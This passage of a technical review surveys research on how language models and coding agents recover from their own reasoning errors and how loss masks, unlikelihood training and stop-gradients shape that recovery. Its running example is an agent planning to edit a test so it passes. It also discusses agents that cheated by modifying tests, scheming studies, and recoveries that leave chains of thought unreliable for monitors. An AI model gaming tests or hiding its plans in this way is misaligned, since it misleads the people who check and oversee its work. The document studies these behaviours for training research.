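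Most models nearly always passed. After a disturbance 30% of the way through the reasoning, QwQ-32B passed on 99.3% of problems, while the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed on 65.3%. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in one chain.

Larger models recovered better here, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. Li and Goyal's detailed results suggest an explanation. Among the models trained on R1's reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model recovered from a distraction at the start in 21% of runs, compared with 48.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the distraction came 80% of the way through, the larger model recovered more often, in 88.5% of runs compared with 80.5%. A more capable model may be better at continuing whatever is in its context, which helps once most of that context is sound. The amount of good reasoning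 around the flaw probably matters more than the size of the model.

Expressions of doubt rose sharply after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. They were only slightly more common in chains that ended correctly, so doubt alone does not explain recovery. However, when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, the new wording expressed less doubt. The models continued in that more confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention, even though the content had not changed. Tidying up reasoning before training on it could carry the same risk.

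Recovery also took extra text. A wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth wrote several times as much after any interruption, including harmless ones.

### The self-correction blind spot

Failing to correct an error can mean that the model does not know better, or that it knows better and carries on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by presenting the same error in two places. In one condition the user's message contains it, for instance the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own unfinished response contains it. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model goes on to reach the right answer, then

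$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's, but 1.9% of the time when the error appeared to be its own. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

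Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several standard collections of example responses, the typical response contains no correcting word such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections shrank its blind spot by 76%. On the school problems, its accuracy after an error in its own response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the reduction in the gap between the two.

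Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning on or off, and its average accuracy after an inserted error was 89.4% with reasoning and 4.5% without. Adding "Wait" after the error raised the second figure to 79.3%, so the model was clearly able to correct these errors but rarely did so in ordinary use without reasoning.

Tsui also collected real errors that small models had made and left uncorrected. Even when Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may not have known how to solve the other problems. Tsui therefore warns against reading 64.5% as the rate at which models overlook their own errors in practice.

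### Mistakes the models made themselves

A fairer version of the inserted-prefix test uses the opening of a wrong answer that a model produced itself. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) took the first 15% of sampled answers and had models continue from them. On competition mathematics, openings from wrong answers reduced accuracy by up to 27.5%, and openings from correct answers raised it by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" did not help models recover from the bad openings. Such an opening may contain no error for the model to find and only commit it to an unpromising method. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar loss of 19.88 percentage points for a model with 14 billion parameters. Letting the model consult parallel attempts at the problem cut the loss to 7.81 points.

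*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that once a model has committed itself to a wrong assumption, such as that certain points in a geometry problem lie on one circle, its later reasoning tends to defend that assumption. Deleting the text from the assumption onward and starting again from there worked better than thinking for longer.

Models also show only modest recovery when nobody has interfered with their reasoning. In *First Try Matters* (2025), the reasoning that models wrote after their first candidate answer seldom changed the result, and the share of these reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. This figure excludes errors that a model corrected before it proposed an answer, and much of the useful correction may happen at that stage.

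Agents may have to undo an action as well as change their reasoning. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents made in simulated customer service and app use. In one case, an agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and received a message that the operation had succeeded. Twelve models then took over just after such errors. Without help, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors it faced. It recovered completely from 16%, which also required finishing the task and, where there was a user, admitting the error. The average correction rate across all twelve models was 2%.

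These figures understate how well an agent could fix its own correctable errors, because some of the errors were impossible to fix and most models inherited another model's history. The results when agents were given help are more informative. Pointing out the mistaken action left the average at 2%, and only a specific repair plan raised it, to 11%. For most of these agents, failing to notice the error was evidently not the only obstacle.

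Reasoning training does not clearly help agents recover. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families when a tool malfunctioned. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to notice the fault and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but they recovered no better.

### Why benchmark accuracy hides weak recovery

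Benchmark accuracy depends on both avoiding errors and recovering from them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures the two separately in unaltered runs. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, though on one set of visual puzzles they still recovered only 23% of the time. On two other benchmarks, both types recovered about equally often, and the reasoning models scored higher because they failed less often. On a logic test, the ordinary models recovered better. When a run contained no detected failure, both types were right 96% to 99% of the time.

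Task success can be a misleading measure of recovery for agents as well. In one environment that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

Reasoning training therefore does teach recovery, but unevenly. Most reasoning models can correct one bad step in otherwise sound work. Whether a model recovers from a longer or earlier diversion depends heavily on how it learned to reason. Li and Goyal tested this by distillation, training small student models on correctly answered mathematics solutions written by one of three teacher models, AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students ended with similar benchmark scores, but those trained on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, the teacher with weak recovery, were significantly worse at recovering.

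Filtering for correct answers evidently did not remove the weakness. Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the style of reasoning. Another possibility is that the teachers differ in how often their correct solutions include a mistake that is later corrected. A filter that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish these solutions from ones without mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then closed the gap. It raised the weak students' recovery scores by 15.3–28.9%, but their benchmark scores by only 5.4–7.6%. Li and Goyal suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning succeeded because it let the students make mistakes and rewarded them for recovering, whereas the teacher's solutions showed them only successful attempts.

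## Leaving the bad steps out of the training loss

If Li and Goyal are right, models learn how to recover by training on attempts that contain mistakes, so supervised training data should contain such attempts too. But ordinary fine-tuning would reinforce the mistakes along with the corrections. The simplest proposed remedy is to mask the mistakes out of the loss.

### The masked loss

A token can play two roles in training. In its target role, it is something the model learns to predict. In its context role, it is part of what the model reads while predicting later tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses every token of a response in both roles. A loss mask removes chosen tokens from the target role only:

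$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mask value $m_t$ is 1 for a token the model should learn to write and 0 for a token it should only use as context. Each prediction still depends on all earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, including the masked ones. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post on training coding agents, compares this masking to the usual treatment of users' messages, which a model uses as context but does not learn to write.

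In the running example, the mask is 0 on the plan to edit the test (A) and 1 on the objection (B) and the repair (C). Suppose the agent currently writes A with probability 5%, B after A with probability 20%, and C after both with probability 90%. The three steps then contribute 3.0, 1.6 and 0.1 to the ordinary loss, so almost two-thirds of it comes from the bad plan, and the mask removes that part. The bad plan's share of the ordinary loss grows as the plan becomes rarer, so training without a mask pushes a well-behaved agent especially hard towards bad plans.

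The goal of masked training is therefore to raise the correction rate without raising the onset rate. Masking cannot guarantee this, because the same parameters determine all the probabilities and the training signal from B and C passes back through the model's processing of A.

Ye and colleagues ask whether masking the errors is equivalent to training on clean data. The two differ because masking lets the model learn to write the repair after reading a bad plan, as well as directly after reading the task.

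### Where to draw the boundary

To build a masked example, a developer

1. finds the first bad step in a response, using a program, a human reader or another model;
2. marks where the bad text begins and where the response turns against it;
3. leaves the whole response in place, so that the model still reads the bad text;
4. sets the mask to 0 between the two marks and to 1 elsewhere, then trains as usual.

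JetBrains Research considers two alternatives. A developer could cut each response at its first mistake, but this would also remove any recovery that followed. The developer could instead delete only the mistake and join what remains, but this would create a record of something that never happened. In the running example, the agent would object to an edit nobody had proposed.

The two marks should enclose only the bad step. Suppose the agent writes, "The test expects 10. I'll make it accept any number. But that would hide the bug, so I'll fix the function." The mask should cover only "I'll make it accept any number."

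| Error in placing the mask | Effect on what the model learns | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts too early | It gets less practice at the sound reasoning before the plan | Some wasted data |
| Starts too late | It learns to begin the bad plan | More bad plans |
| Ends too early | It learns to finish a bad plan that it has begun | Fewer corrections |
| Ends too late | It learns to make the repair but not to raise the objection | Little gain in corrections |

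Masking the objection along with the bad step is an easy error to overlook. If the mask also covers "But that would hide the bug", the agent learns to fix the function only once an objection is in the text, and in use it has to raise that objection itself.

The start of the mask is hard to place when the reasoning is misaligned. A wrong sum has a first wrong digit, but an agent may lead up to a misaligned plan by remarking that a test is too strict, or that the user only wants the test to pass. Each remark might be harmless in another response. A developer who masks only the explicit decision still trains the agent to write the remarks that lead to it.

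Deciding whether to mask a step takes judgement even for ordinary coding errors. In one run that JetBrains Research describes, the agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, got a single line wrong, and corrected it two steps later. The labels applied to whole steps, so the researchers had to either mask a mostly sound script or train on the faulty line. They left the step unmasked.

Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *Model Sees but Does Not Learn*, avoided such judgements by masking very broadly. They used mathematics solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. In 12,000 solutions that contained checking, another model located the final check, and the researchers inserted "Wait!" there and left everything before it out of the loss. This excluded the early errors, but also the sound reasoning and any earlier corrections. They also trained on the full text of 8,000 solutions without checks, so the model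 still had examples of how to begin a solution.

The masked version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 67.8% for the same model trained without a mask. It also did better on the two other benchmarks. Masking helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether it mattered that the masked text contained errors. Testing that would have required a third model, trained with a mask over the same amount of correct reasoning.

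Another test gives some evidence that the masked model had learned to check its work. Adding one "Wait!" while it was answering raised its MATH score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for the unmasked model. On easier school problems, the extra word slightly raised the masked model's score and slightly lowered the unmasked model's.

### A controlled test on synthetic mathematics

Ye and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, because their program inserted every error and they therefore knew exactly where each one began and ended. In their problems, each sentence of a solution computes one quantity from others. At the start of a sentence, the program sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that the model could not yet compute, followed immediately by a marker retracting it. At an error rate of 50%, half of the steps had at least one error before them. Some had several, so a solution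 contained about one error for every correct step.

The researchers trained models from scratch with and without a mask over the wrong names. All the models got the same number of training tokens, so those given errors trained on fewer problems. The hardest problems in the table below needed 23 operations, although no problem in that training set needed more than 15.

| Error rate in training | Average accuracy, no mask | Average accuracy, masked | Hardest problems, no mask | Hardest problems, masked |
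|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Training on more errors improved results, raising accuracy on the hardest problems from 78% to about 94%. The mask barely changed the averages. It helped at most of the error rates on the hardest problems shown here, which put the question before the description. When the question came last, the mask lowered accuracy on equally hard problems from 91.6% to 87.8% at a 20% error rate. Ye and colleagues conclude that masking is generally unnecessary.

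Both versions improved by about the same amount, so learning to predict the errors added little. The benefit must come mainly from practice at taking back an error and writing the correct step after it, which both versions included.

Final accuracy does not measure how often a model makes a bad step, so Ye and colleagues also counted how often the models took back a step. Models trained at a 20% error rate did so fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even without a mask. At 50%, the unmasked models took back two to four steps per problem. Masking reduced this number, and thus how often the models made bad steps, even though accuracy hardly changed.

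In these problems, a retraction adds only a few words. The same pattern would be much more worrying in a coding agent, which may act on a bad plan before dropping it.

### When the model has already finished its main training

The training data for the models in the table included errors and corrections from the start. Developers more often want to add recovery to an existing model, so Ye and colleagues tried to teach it to a model that had been trained only on correct solutions.

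Their probe had shown that detecting errors took almost no extra work. They then used the probe to rewind the model to the end of the previous sentence whenever it detected an error, and let the model try again. This raised accuracy on one of the hardest test sets only from 78% to about 80%, whereas training with corrections from the start raised it to about 95%. Rewinding lets the model sample again but doesn't teach it to find a different step.

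They then tried low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of additional ones. With a 20% error rate and the fewest additional parameters, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% without a mask but only to 90.5% with one. Adding more parameters narrowed the gap, but the best LoRA result at this error rate was only 92.9%. Continuing to train all the parameters reached 96.9% with or without a mask, but doubled the total training compute.

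Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections belong in a model's main training and strongly discourage adding them by fine-tuning. That advice may be too pessimistic for current models, because theirs had never seen a correction before fine-tuning, while today's reasoning models produce them regularly. Tsui's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B greatly improved its correction of inserted errors, which also suggests that ordinary pretraining gives fine-tuning more to build on than Ye and colleagues' models had. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that masks are unnecessary in fine-tuning because they were unnecessary in training from scratch.

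### Why random errors may understate the risk

Ye and colleagues explain that a model can train on so many errors and seldom write them because the errors are random. Suppose that a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and that half the training examples take a wrong one. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one 6.25%. A model that always chooses the most probable continuation will never choose a wrong one.

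The outcome depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, a model that had learned these probabilities exactly would still err half the time. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the error rate to 20%.

Now suppose that the errors are systematic, so that every error is the same wrong continuation. The data contain as many errors as before, but this continuation has a probability of 50%, against 25% for each of the two correct ones. A model that chooses the most probable continuation will always be wrong. Lowering the temperature previously made errors less common, but here lowering it to 0.5 raises the error rate from 50% to 67%.

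Misaligned plans are likely to be systematic. An agent that cannot make a test pass honestly has a few obvious shortcuts, and editing the test is one of them. Across thousands of training examples, the same plan would recur in similar situations. At the low rates developers would normally use, the correct continuation would still be the most probable, but random sampling would sometimes produce the bad plan.

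The errors in the synthetic data were also unusually easy to reject. Each was only a name, with no calculation or argument supporting it, and the marker followed immediately. A plan to cheat may run for several paragraphs and include plausible reasons. A model might learn to write these reasons without learning to reject them as reliably as it rejects a misplaced name.

The marker itself can cause harm if it follows a correct step. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues made easily generated "fake" errors by inserting the name of a quantity from later in the solution. Sometimes the model could already have computed that quantity, so the supposed error was a valid step. At error rates of 10% and 20%, fake errors worked nearly as well as real ones. At 50%, average accuracy fell to 74.6% without a mask and 73.1% with one, probably because the models learned to retract correct steps. The mask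 could not prevent this because it covered the supposed error but left the retraction in the loss.

### Masking a whole wrong answer

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) worked with errors that language models had made themselves. They used tags to divide each training example into an initial answer, a critique and, if the answer was wrong, a revision. When the initial answer was wrong, they left all of it out of the loss and trained on the critique and revision. When it was right, they trained on both the answer and the critique, and taught the model to stop there.

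Tags make the boundary easy to find, but not exact. A wrong answer may contain several sound steps before its first error, and this mask removes them from the loss too. This should do little harm, because the correct answers in the rest of the data also train the model to start well.

As a control, Han and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the mask, and it scored consistently lower across the benchmarks tested. They attribute this to the model learning the faulty reasoning. The result conflicts with what Ye and colleagues found when training from scratch, but agrees with their low-rank fine-tuning result, since both involved a model that had finished its main training.

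On its own, however, the masked fine-tuning lowered the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-7B from 43.6% to 39.2% and that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 34.1% to 26.5%, although Llama 3.1 8B improved. Qwen2.5-7B did become better at judging its own mathematics answers, with accuracy rising from 56% to 72%. The models needed reinforcement learning afterwards to turn better judgement into better answers. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% on the benchmarks, compared with 46.6% after reinforcement learning alone.

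### Failed runs of coding agents

Failed attempts make up much of the data that researchers collect from coding agents. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of about 25,000 runs, 61% of which had not fixed the bug. The usual practice, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), trains only on runs that reached a correct result. Step rejection fine-tuning also trains on the failed runs, but masks their harmful steps in the training loss.

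A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, read each run and labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without information about whether the run had succeeded. Labelling 5,000 failed runs cost $660. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations of 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful runs, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
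|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| Failed runs, no mask | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, masked | 29.7% |
| All runs, no mask | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only (RFT) | 30.9% |
| All runs, with only the failed ones masked | 32.2% |
| All runs, with both kinds masked | 29.4% |

Discarding the failed runs gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and masking their harmful steps gained 3.7. Masking therefore beat discarding by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. This is a small difference because two models trained in the same way from different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The researchers checked the mask more thoroughly on the failed runs alone, training three models without it and two with it, and the mask still helped by about 1.1 points.

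Much of the improvement did not depend on masking, since training on failed runs alone, without masking, raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%. JetBrains Research suggests that the model learned how a stronger model reasons and uses its tools, even from unsuccessful runs.

The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps the researchers had labelled by hand, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. The "masked" model therefore still trained on most of the harmful steps, so a better critic might produce a larger gain.

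Contrary to this expectation, also masking the steps that the critic flagged in successful runs reduced the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, although these were only 4.1% of the steps in those runs. Part of the drop may be due to chance, and some steps that looked like detours may have helped the agent find the fix.

Slinko and colleagues say that their method teaches a model to recover without reproducing errors, but they measured only how many issues the model resolved, not its onset rate or correction rate. A failed run may not contain any recovery, so the gain could have come from extra practice at searching files and writing tests, with no change in how the model responds to its own mistakes.

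Other researchers have treated the mask as routine. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 6,548 successful runs with a mask over turns that contained badly formatted commands. The reported success rate rose from about 11% to 20%, but this compares the model before and after all of the fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) masked steps associated with execution errors such as failed tool calls, and also moved from easier to harder tasks during training. The two changes together added 3.8 points, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the mask either.

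Masks of this kind rely on error messages, so they miss an agent that edits a test to hide a bug. Tao and colleagues instead discarded about 500 low-quality runs that had passed all the tests, including runs in which the agent had cheated by modifying the tests. The model then resolved 41.0% of issues, up from 40.4%. Discarding such runs avoids training on the cheating, but it also gives the model no practice at abandoning a plan to cheat.

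### Actively lowering the probability of bad text

A mask stops training from encouraging the bad text directly, but does not discourage it. One way to discourage it is unlikelihood training, which replaces the usual loss on a bad token with

$$-\log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

This loss is about 2.3 if the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore most heavily penalizes the bad tokens that the model is most likely to write.

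Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compared ordinary training with masking and unlikelihood training, two forms of an approach they call SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). In their first experiment, they continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts. Ordinary training made the model's own writing considerably more toxic. Masking or unlikelihood training on the toxic passages largely avoided this, and it made the model's internal states more useful for recognising toxicity than ordinary training did.

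In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about fictitious authors and tried to stop it from writing those authors' names. The model then answered questions that contained the names.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

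The original model often copied the name from the question, but the masked model rarely did, even though its loss contained no penalty for names. It wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject. Because the probabilities of all the tokens at a position must add up to 1, training that raises the probability of other ways to begin an answer lowers the probability of beginning with a name.

The same effect could help with recovery. Masking the plan to edit the test does not itself make that plan less likely, but training on examples in which the agent goes straight to the faulty function could. Masked recoveries should therefore work better when mixed with good runs than alone. Han and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both used such mixtures, but neither tested how much the good runs contributed.

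Unlikelihood training suppressed names slightly better than masking, but wrong labels do more harm with it. Wang and colleagues masked all passages that were definitely or possibly toxic. They applied the unlikelihood loss only to the definitely toxic ones, because extending it to the possibly toxic ones harmed the model. Even then, the model was worse than the masked model at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

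Wrong labels would be a serious problem for unlikelihood training on reasoning. If a critic flags a sound step, masking loses that step as training data, but unlikelihood training teaches the agent to avoid it. With the critic that Slinko and colleagues used, this would happen to about 40% of the flagged steps. Bad plans also consist mostly of ordinary words such as "change" and "test", which the agent needs in good plans too.

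Both experiments had an unmasked control, and they are the clearest evidence that a mask can keep a model from generating text that appears in its training data. Neither tested recovery, because nothing in the data corrected the toxic posts or the names.

### Training on failed reasoning without a mask

The opposite approach is to train on failures in full. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Tian, Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics questions and questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They sorted the responses by whether the final answer matched the answer key, then fine-tuned five models separately on each group.

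After training on mathematics, the models given matching responses did slightly better on mathematics in three of five cases. But on general reasoning tests, the models given non-matching responses scored higher every time, by 12 points on average. After training on MMLU questions, the models given non-matching responses again averaged higher outside the training subject, but only by about 2 points on mathematics and 1 point on other reasoning tests.

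Tian and colleagues argue that failed responses contain useful reasoning. In one, the model used a sound method but misread the scale of a graph, so it calculated a speed of 64 miles per hour, twice the correct figure. They also argue that failed responses are more varied than successful ones, and that this variety keeps the model from memorising a few solution patterns. Models trained on failed responses used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often.

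Many of the responses marked as failures may not have been failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics responses that did not match the answer key (71%) to evaluation errors, meaning wrong answer keys or correct answers that the grading software could not read. The share was only 23% for the MMLU questions, where the benefit was much smaller. The 12-point gain is therefore not strong evidence for training on bad reasoning. Filtering by the answer key may also have selected different kinds of questions for the two groups.

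These results conflict less with those of Slinko and colleagues than they might seem to. Slinko and colleagues found that unmasked failures lowered performance on the task the model was training for, while Tian and colleagues found that training on failures helped mainly on other tasks. Tian and colleagues also trained no masked version, so they could not tell whether the errors themselves helped or only the sound reasoning around them. In the graph problem, for instance, a mask could have removed the misread scale from the loss and kept the rest of the solution.

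## What a masked error can still teach

A loss mask keeps a model from being trained to produce a bad step, but the step stays in the context while the model is trained on what comes next. A discussion of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raised the question of whether this can do harm. Scheming means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deceptive and covert actions. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though part of the drop may have come from the models recognising the tests.

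The training rewarded a model for raising a problem before breaking any rule. The researchers left out cases where a model misbehaves first and then earns a reward for admitting it, because earlier work suggested that exposure to misaligned examples makes further misalignment more likely. In an online discussion of the study, a reader proposed including such cases by putting the misbehaviour in the prompt, letting the model write a confession, and reinforcing only the confession. One of the researchers replied that this was possible and that lack of time was the main reason they had not tried it.

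Another commenter expected the proposal to make the model more likely to tell the kind of lie it was confessing. In their experience, models learn facts that appear only in system or user messages during fine-tuning, even though a loss mask covers those messages. They thought the only remedy was to stop gradients, which determine how training adjusts the parameters, from passing through the misbehaviour at all. The commenter described no experiment to support this. Learning a fact is also different from acquiring a habit, since a model might learn from masked text that some agent once edited a test without becoming more likely to edit one itself.

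### Two routes for the training signal

The commenter is right that a mask leaves a route open. At each position in a text, a transformer computes hidden states, the internal numbers that represent what it has read so far, and later positions draw on those states. Let $A$ be the bad plan, $R$ the recovery that follows it (the objection and the repair), and $h_A$ the hidden states at the plan's tokens. The parameters $\theta$ affect the loss on the recovery in two ways, because they determine both what $h_A$ contains and how the model uses it afterwards:

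$$\mathcal{L}_R(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(R \mid x, A) = \ell\bigl(\theta,\, h_A(\theta)\bigr)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_R = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial h_A}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_A}}_{\text{passed back through } A}$$

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) uses the same fact when it computes the gradient of a next-token loss with respect to both the current hidden states and those stored from earlier positions.

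In the running example, the direct term changes how the agent gets from the states at "I'll make it accept any number" to the words "But that would hide the bug". The passed-back term changes the states themselves, so that they hold more information useful for producing the objection. Training can achieve a lot this way. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) froze a language model and trained only a set of artificial states placed before the text. Those states had no loss of their own, so their entire training signal was passed back from the loss on later tokens.

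### What a mask removes and what a stop-gradient removes

A stop-gradient blocks that route. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) defines it as an operation that leaves the model's forward computation unchanged but treats its input as a constant during backpropagation. The commenter's version would run the model up to the end of the lie with gradients off, store the hidden states, then run the confession with gradients on.

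To see what this does to the onset rate $p(A)$, suppose training takes one small step of plain gradient descent, of size $\eta$, on a response that opens with the bad plan. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of $\log P_\theta(A \mid x)$, which points in the direction that makes the plan more probable. Let $d$ and $b$ be the direct and passed-back parts of the gradient of $\log P_\theta(R \mid x, A)$. Under ordinary training, the plan's log-probability changes by approximately

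$$\Delta \log P_\theta(A \mid x) \approx \eta\,\bigl(g_A \cdot g_A + g_A \cdot d + g_A \cdot b\bigr)$$

The first product is a square, so it can only raise the plan's probability. The other two are positive if the changes that help the model write the recovery also make the plan more likely, and negative if those changes make it less likely.

| Training on the example | Practice at writing the plan, $g_A \cdot g_A$ | Direct effect of the recovery, $g_A \cdot d$ | Effect passed back through the plan, $g_A \cdot b$ |
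|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | stays | stays | stays |
| Loss mask on the plan | removed | stays | stays |
| Stop-gradient on the plan | removed | stays | removed |

A mask thus removes the only term that is certain to do harm. Neither method guarantees that $p(A)$ stays the same, because the same parameters produce the plan and the recovery, and $g_A \cdot d$ need not be zero. For instance, when an agent practises writing "changing the test would hide the bug", the words "changing the test" may also become more likely at the start of a response, where they could begin a plan to change the test. But the agent also practises writing "I'll fix the function", which may become a more common opening and leave less probability for the bad plan. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

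The confession itself is also a risk, because it describes the misconduct in the model's own voice. A sentence such as "I edited the test so that it would pass" remains a training target under both methods. If models do pick up bad habits from confession training, such sentences are at least as likely a cause as the gradient that flows through the lie.

A stop-gradient might make matters worse. If the passed-back term is negative, removing it raises the onset rate. That term may also help a model notice its errors. Wang and colleagues point out that, under a mask, training shapes the hidden state of a risky token only to help predict later acceptable tokens, and their masked model got better at recognising toxic text. With a stop-gradient, an agent could still learn to use any warning signs already in its hidden states, but training on the recovery would strengthen them less.

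Switching gradients off for the whole bad plan also gives the agent no training in writing "But", the word that begins its objection. A model predicts each token from the state at the position before it, so it predicts "But" from the state at the plan's last token. Gradients therefore have to resume one token early, which lets through a small part of the training signal that the method was meant to block.

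### Why plausible errors do more harm as context

The derivation shows where a training signal can go, but not how much it matters. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured the effects of the target role and the context role separately. They replaced about 10% of the words in ordinary training text, putting the wrong word in the training targets, the context, or both. For example, "door" in "She unlocked the door and walked into the house" might be replaced with "phone".

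| Condition | Word the model learns to predict | Word it reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | door | door |
| Error as target only | phone | door |
| Error as context only | door | phone |
| Error in both roles | phone | phone |
| Loss mask | none | phone |

The study compared two kinds of error. Random errors were drawn from anywhere in the vocabulary, while plausible errors were words that a small language model rated as likely to come next, though not among its top choices. Damage was the increase in the trained model's average loss on clean text.

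Plausible and random errors did similar damage when they served as both context and targets. Plausible errors did less damage than random ones when used only as targets, but more when used only as context. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models of several sizes trained from scratch, and in Qwen3 models that were already pretrained. With plausible errors, the context-only GPT-2 model did worse than the target-only one on 95.1% of 19,531 test passages, but with random errors it did better on 99.6%.

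A likely reason is that a random word looks wrong, so the model can learn to ignore it. "Phone" fits after "She unlocked the", so the model has no cue to ignore it and learns to predict that someone who unlocks a phone will then walk into a house.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to repair the damage from plausible errors by masking the loss on the wrong words, whose exact locations they knew. This did not help. It recovered −0.3% of the damage in SmolLM2 and −13% in GPT-2, where the masked model ended up slightly worse than the unmasked one. Part of that may come from having fewer training targets, since the mask removed about a tenth of them.

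A reliability flag worked much better. The software kept every word and its loss, but added a learned signal to the model's input wherever a word was wrong. The model predicts each word before reading it, so a flag could affect only later predictions. The flags undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. The same number of flags placed at random positions in GPT-2 undid none of it.

### Why a correction is different from unchanged text

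This result does not show that masks fail in recovery training. The text after "phone" continues as if the word were still "door", the same flaw that affected scheduled sampling, whereas the later text in a good recovery example responds to the error. For example, "But that would hide the bug" makes sense only because the agent has just proposed to change the test, so the model learns to treat the bad plan correctly, as something to object to.

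Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They separately varied how well replacement words fitted the preceding text and the following text. Words that were more plausible after the preceding text did more damage as context when the following text did not fit them, but slightly less when it did.

Recovery data can still have unwanted effects, depending on how a developer builds it. Suppose the agent plans to edit the test, then repairs the function instead without mentioning the change of plan. The outcome is good, but the example teaches the agent that a stated plan is a poor guide to what it will do next. Training on many silent recoveries could make chains of thought a less reliable guide to an agent's actions. For people who monitor agents by reading their chains of thought, that harm would outweigh the benefit of the recoveries.

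Joining a model's bad reasoning to a separately written solution could cause similar trouble. Yuan and colleagues let a language model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, then returned to the original. The first human word after the switch was harder to predict than it was after 32 random tokens. The mismatch was worst when the model always chose its most probable next token. A correction should therefore respond to the particular mistake before it, which is easier if its author has read the mistake.

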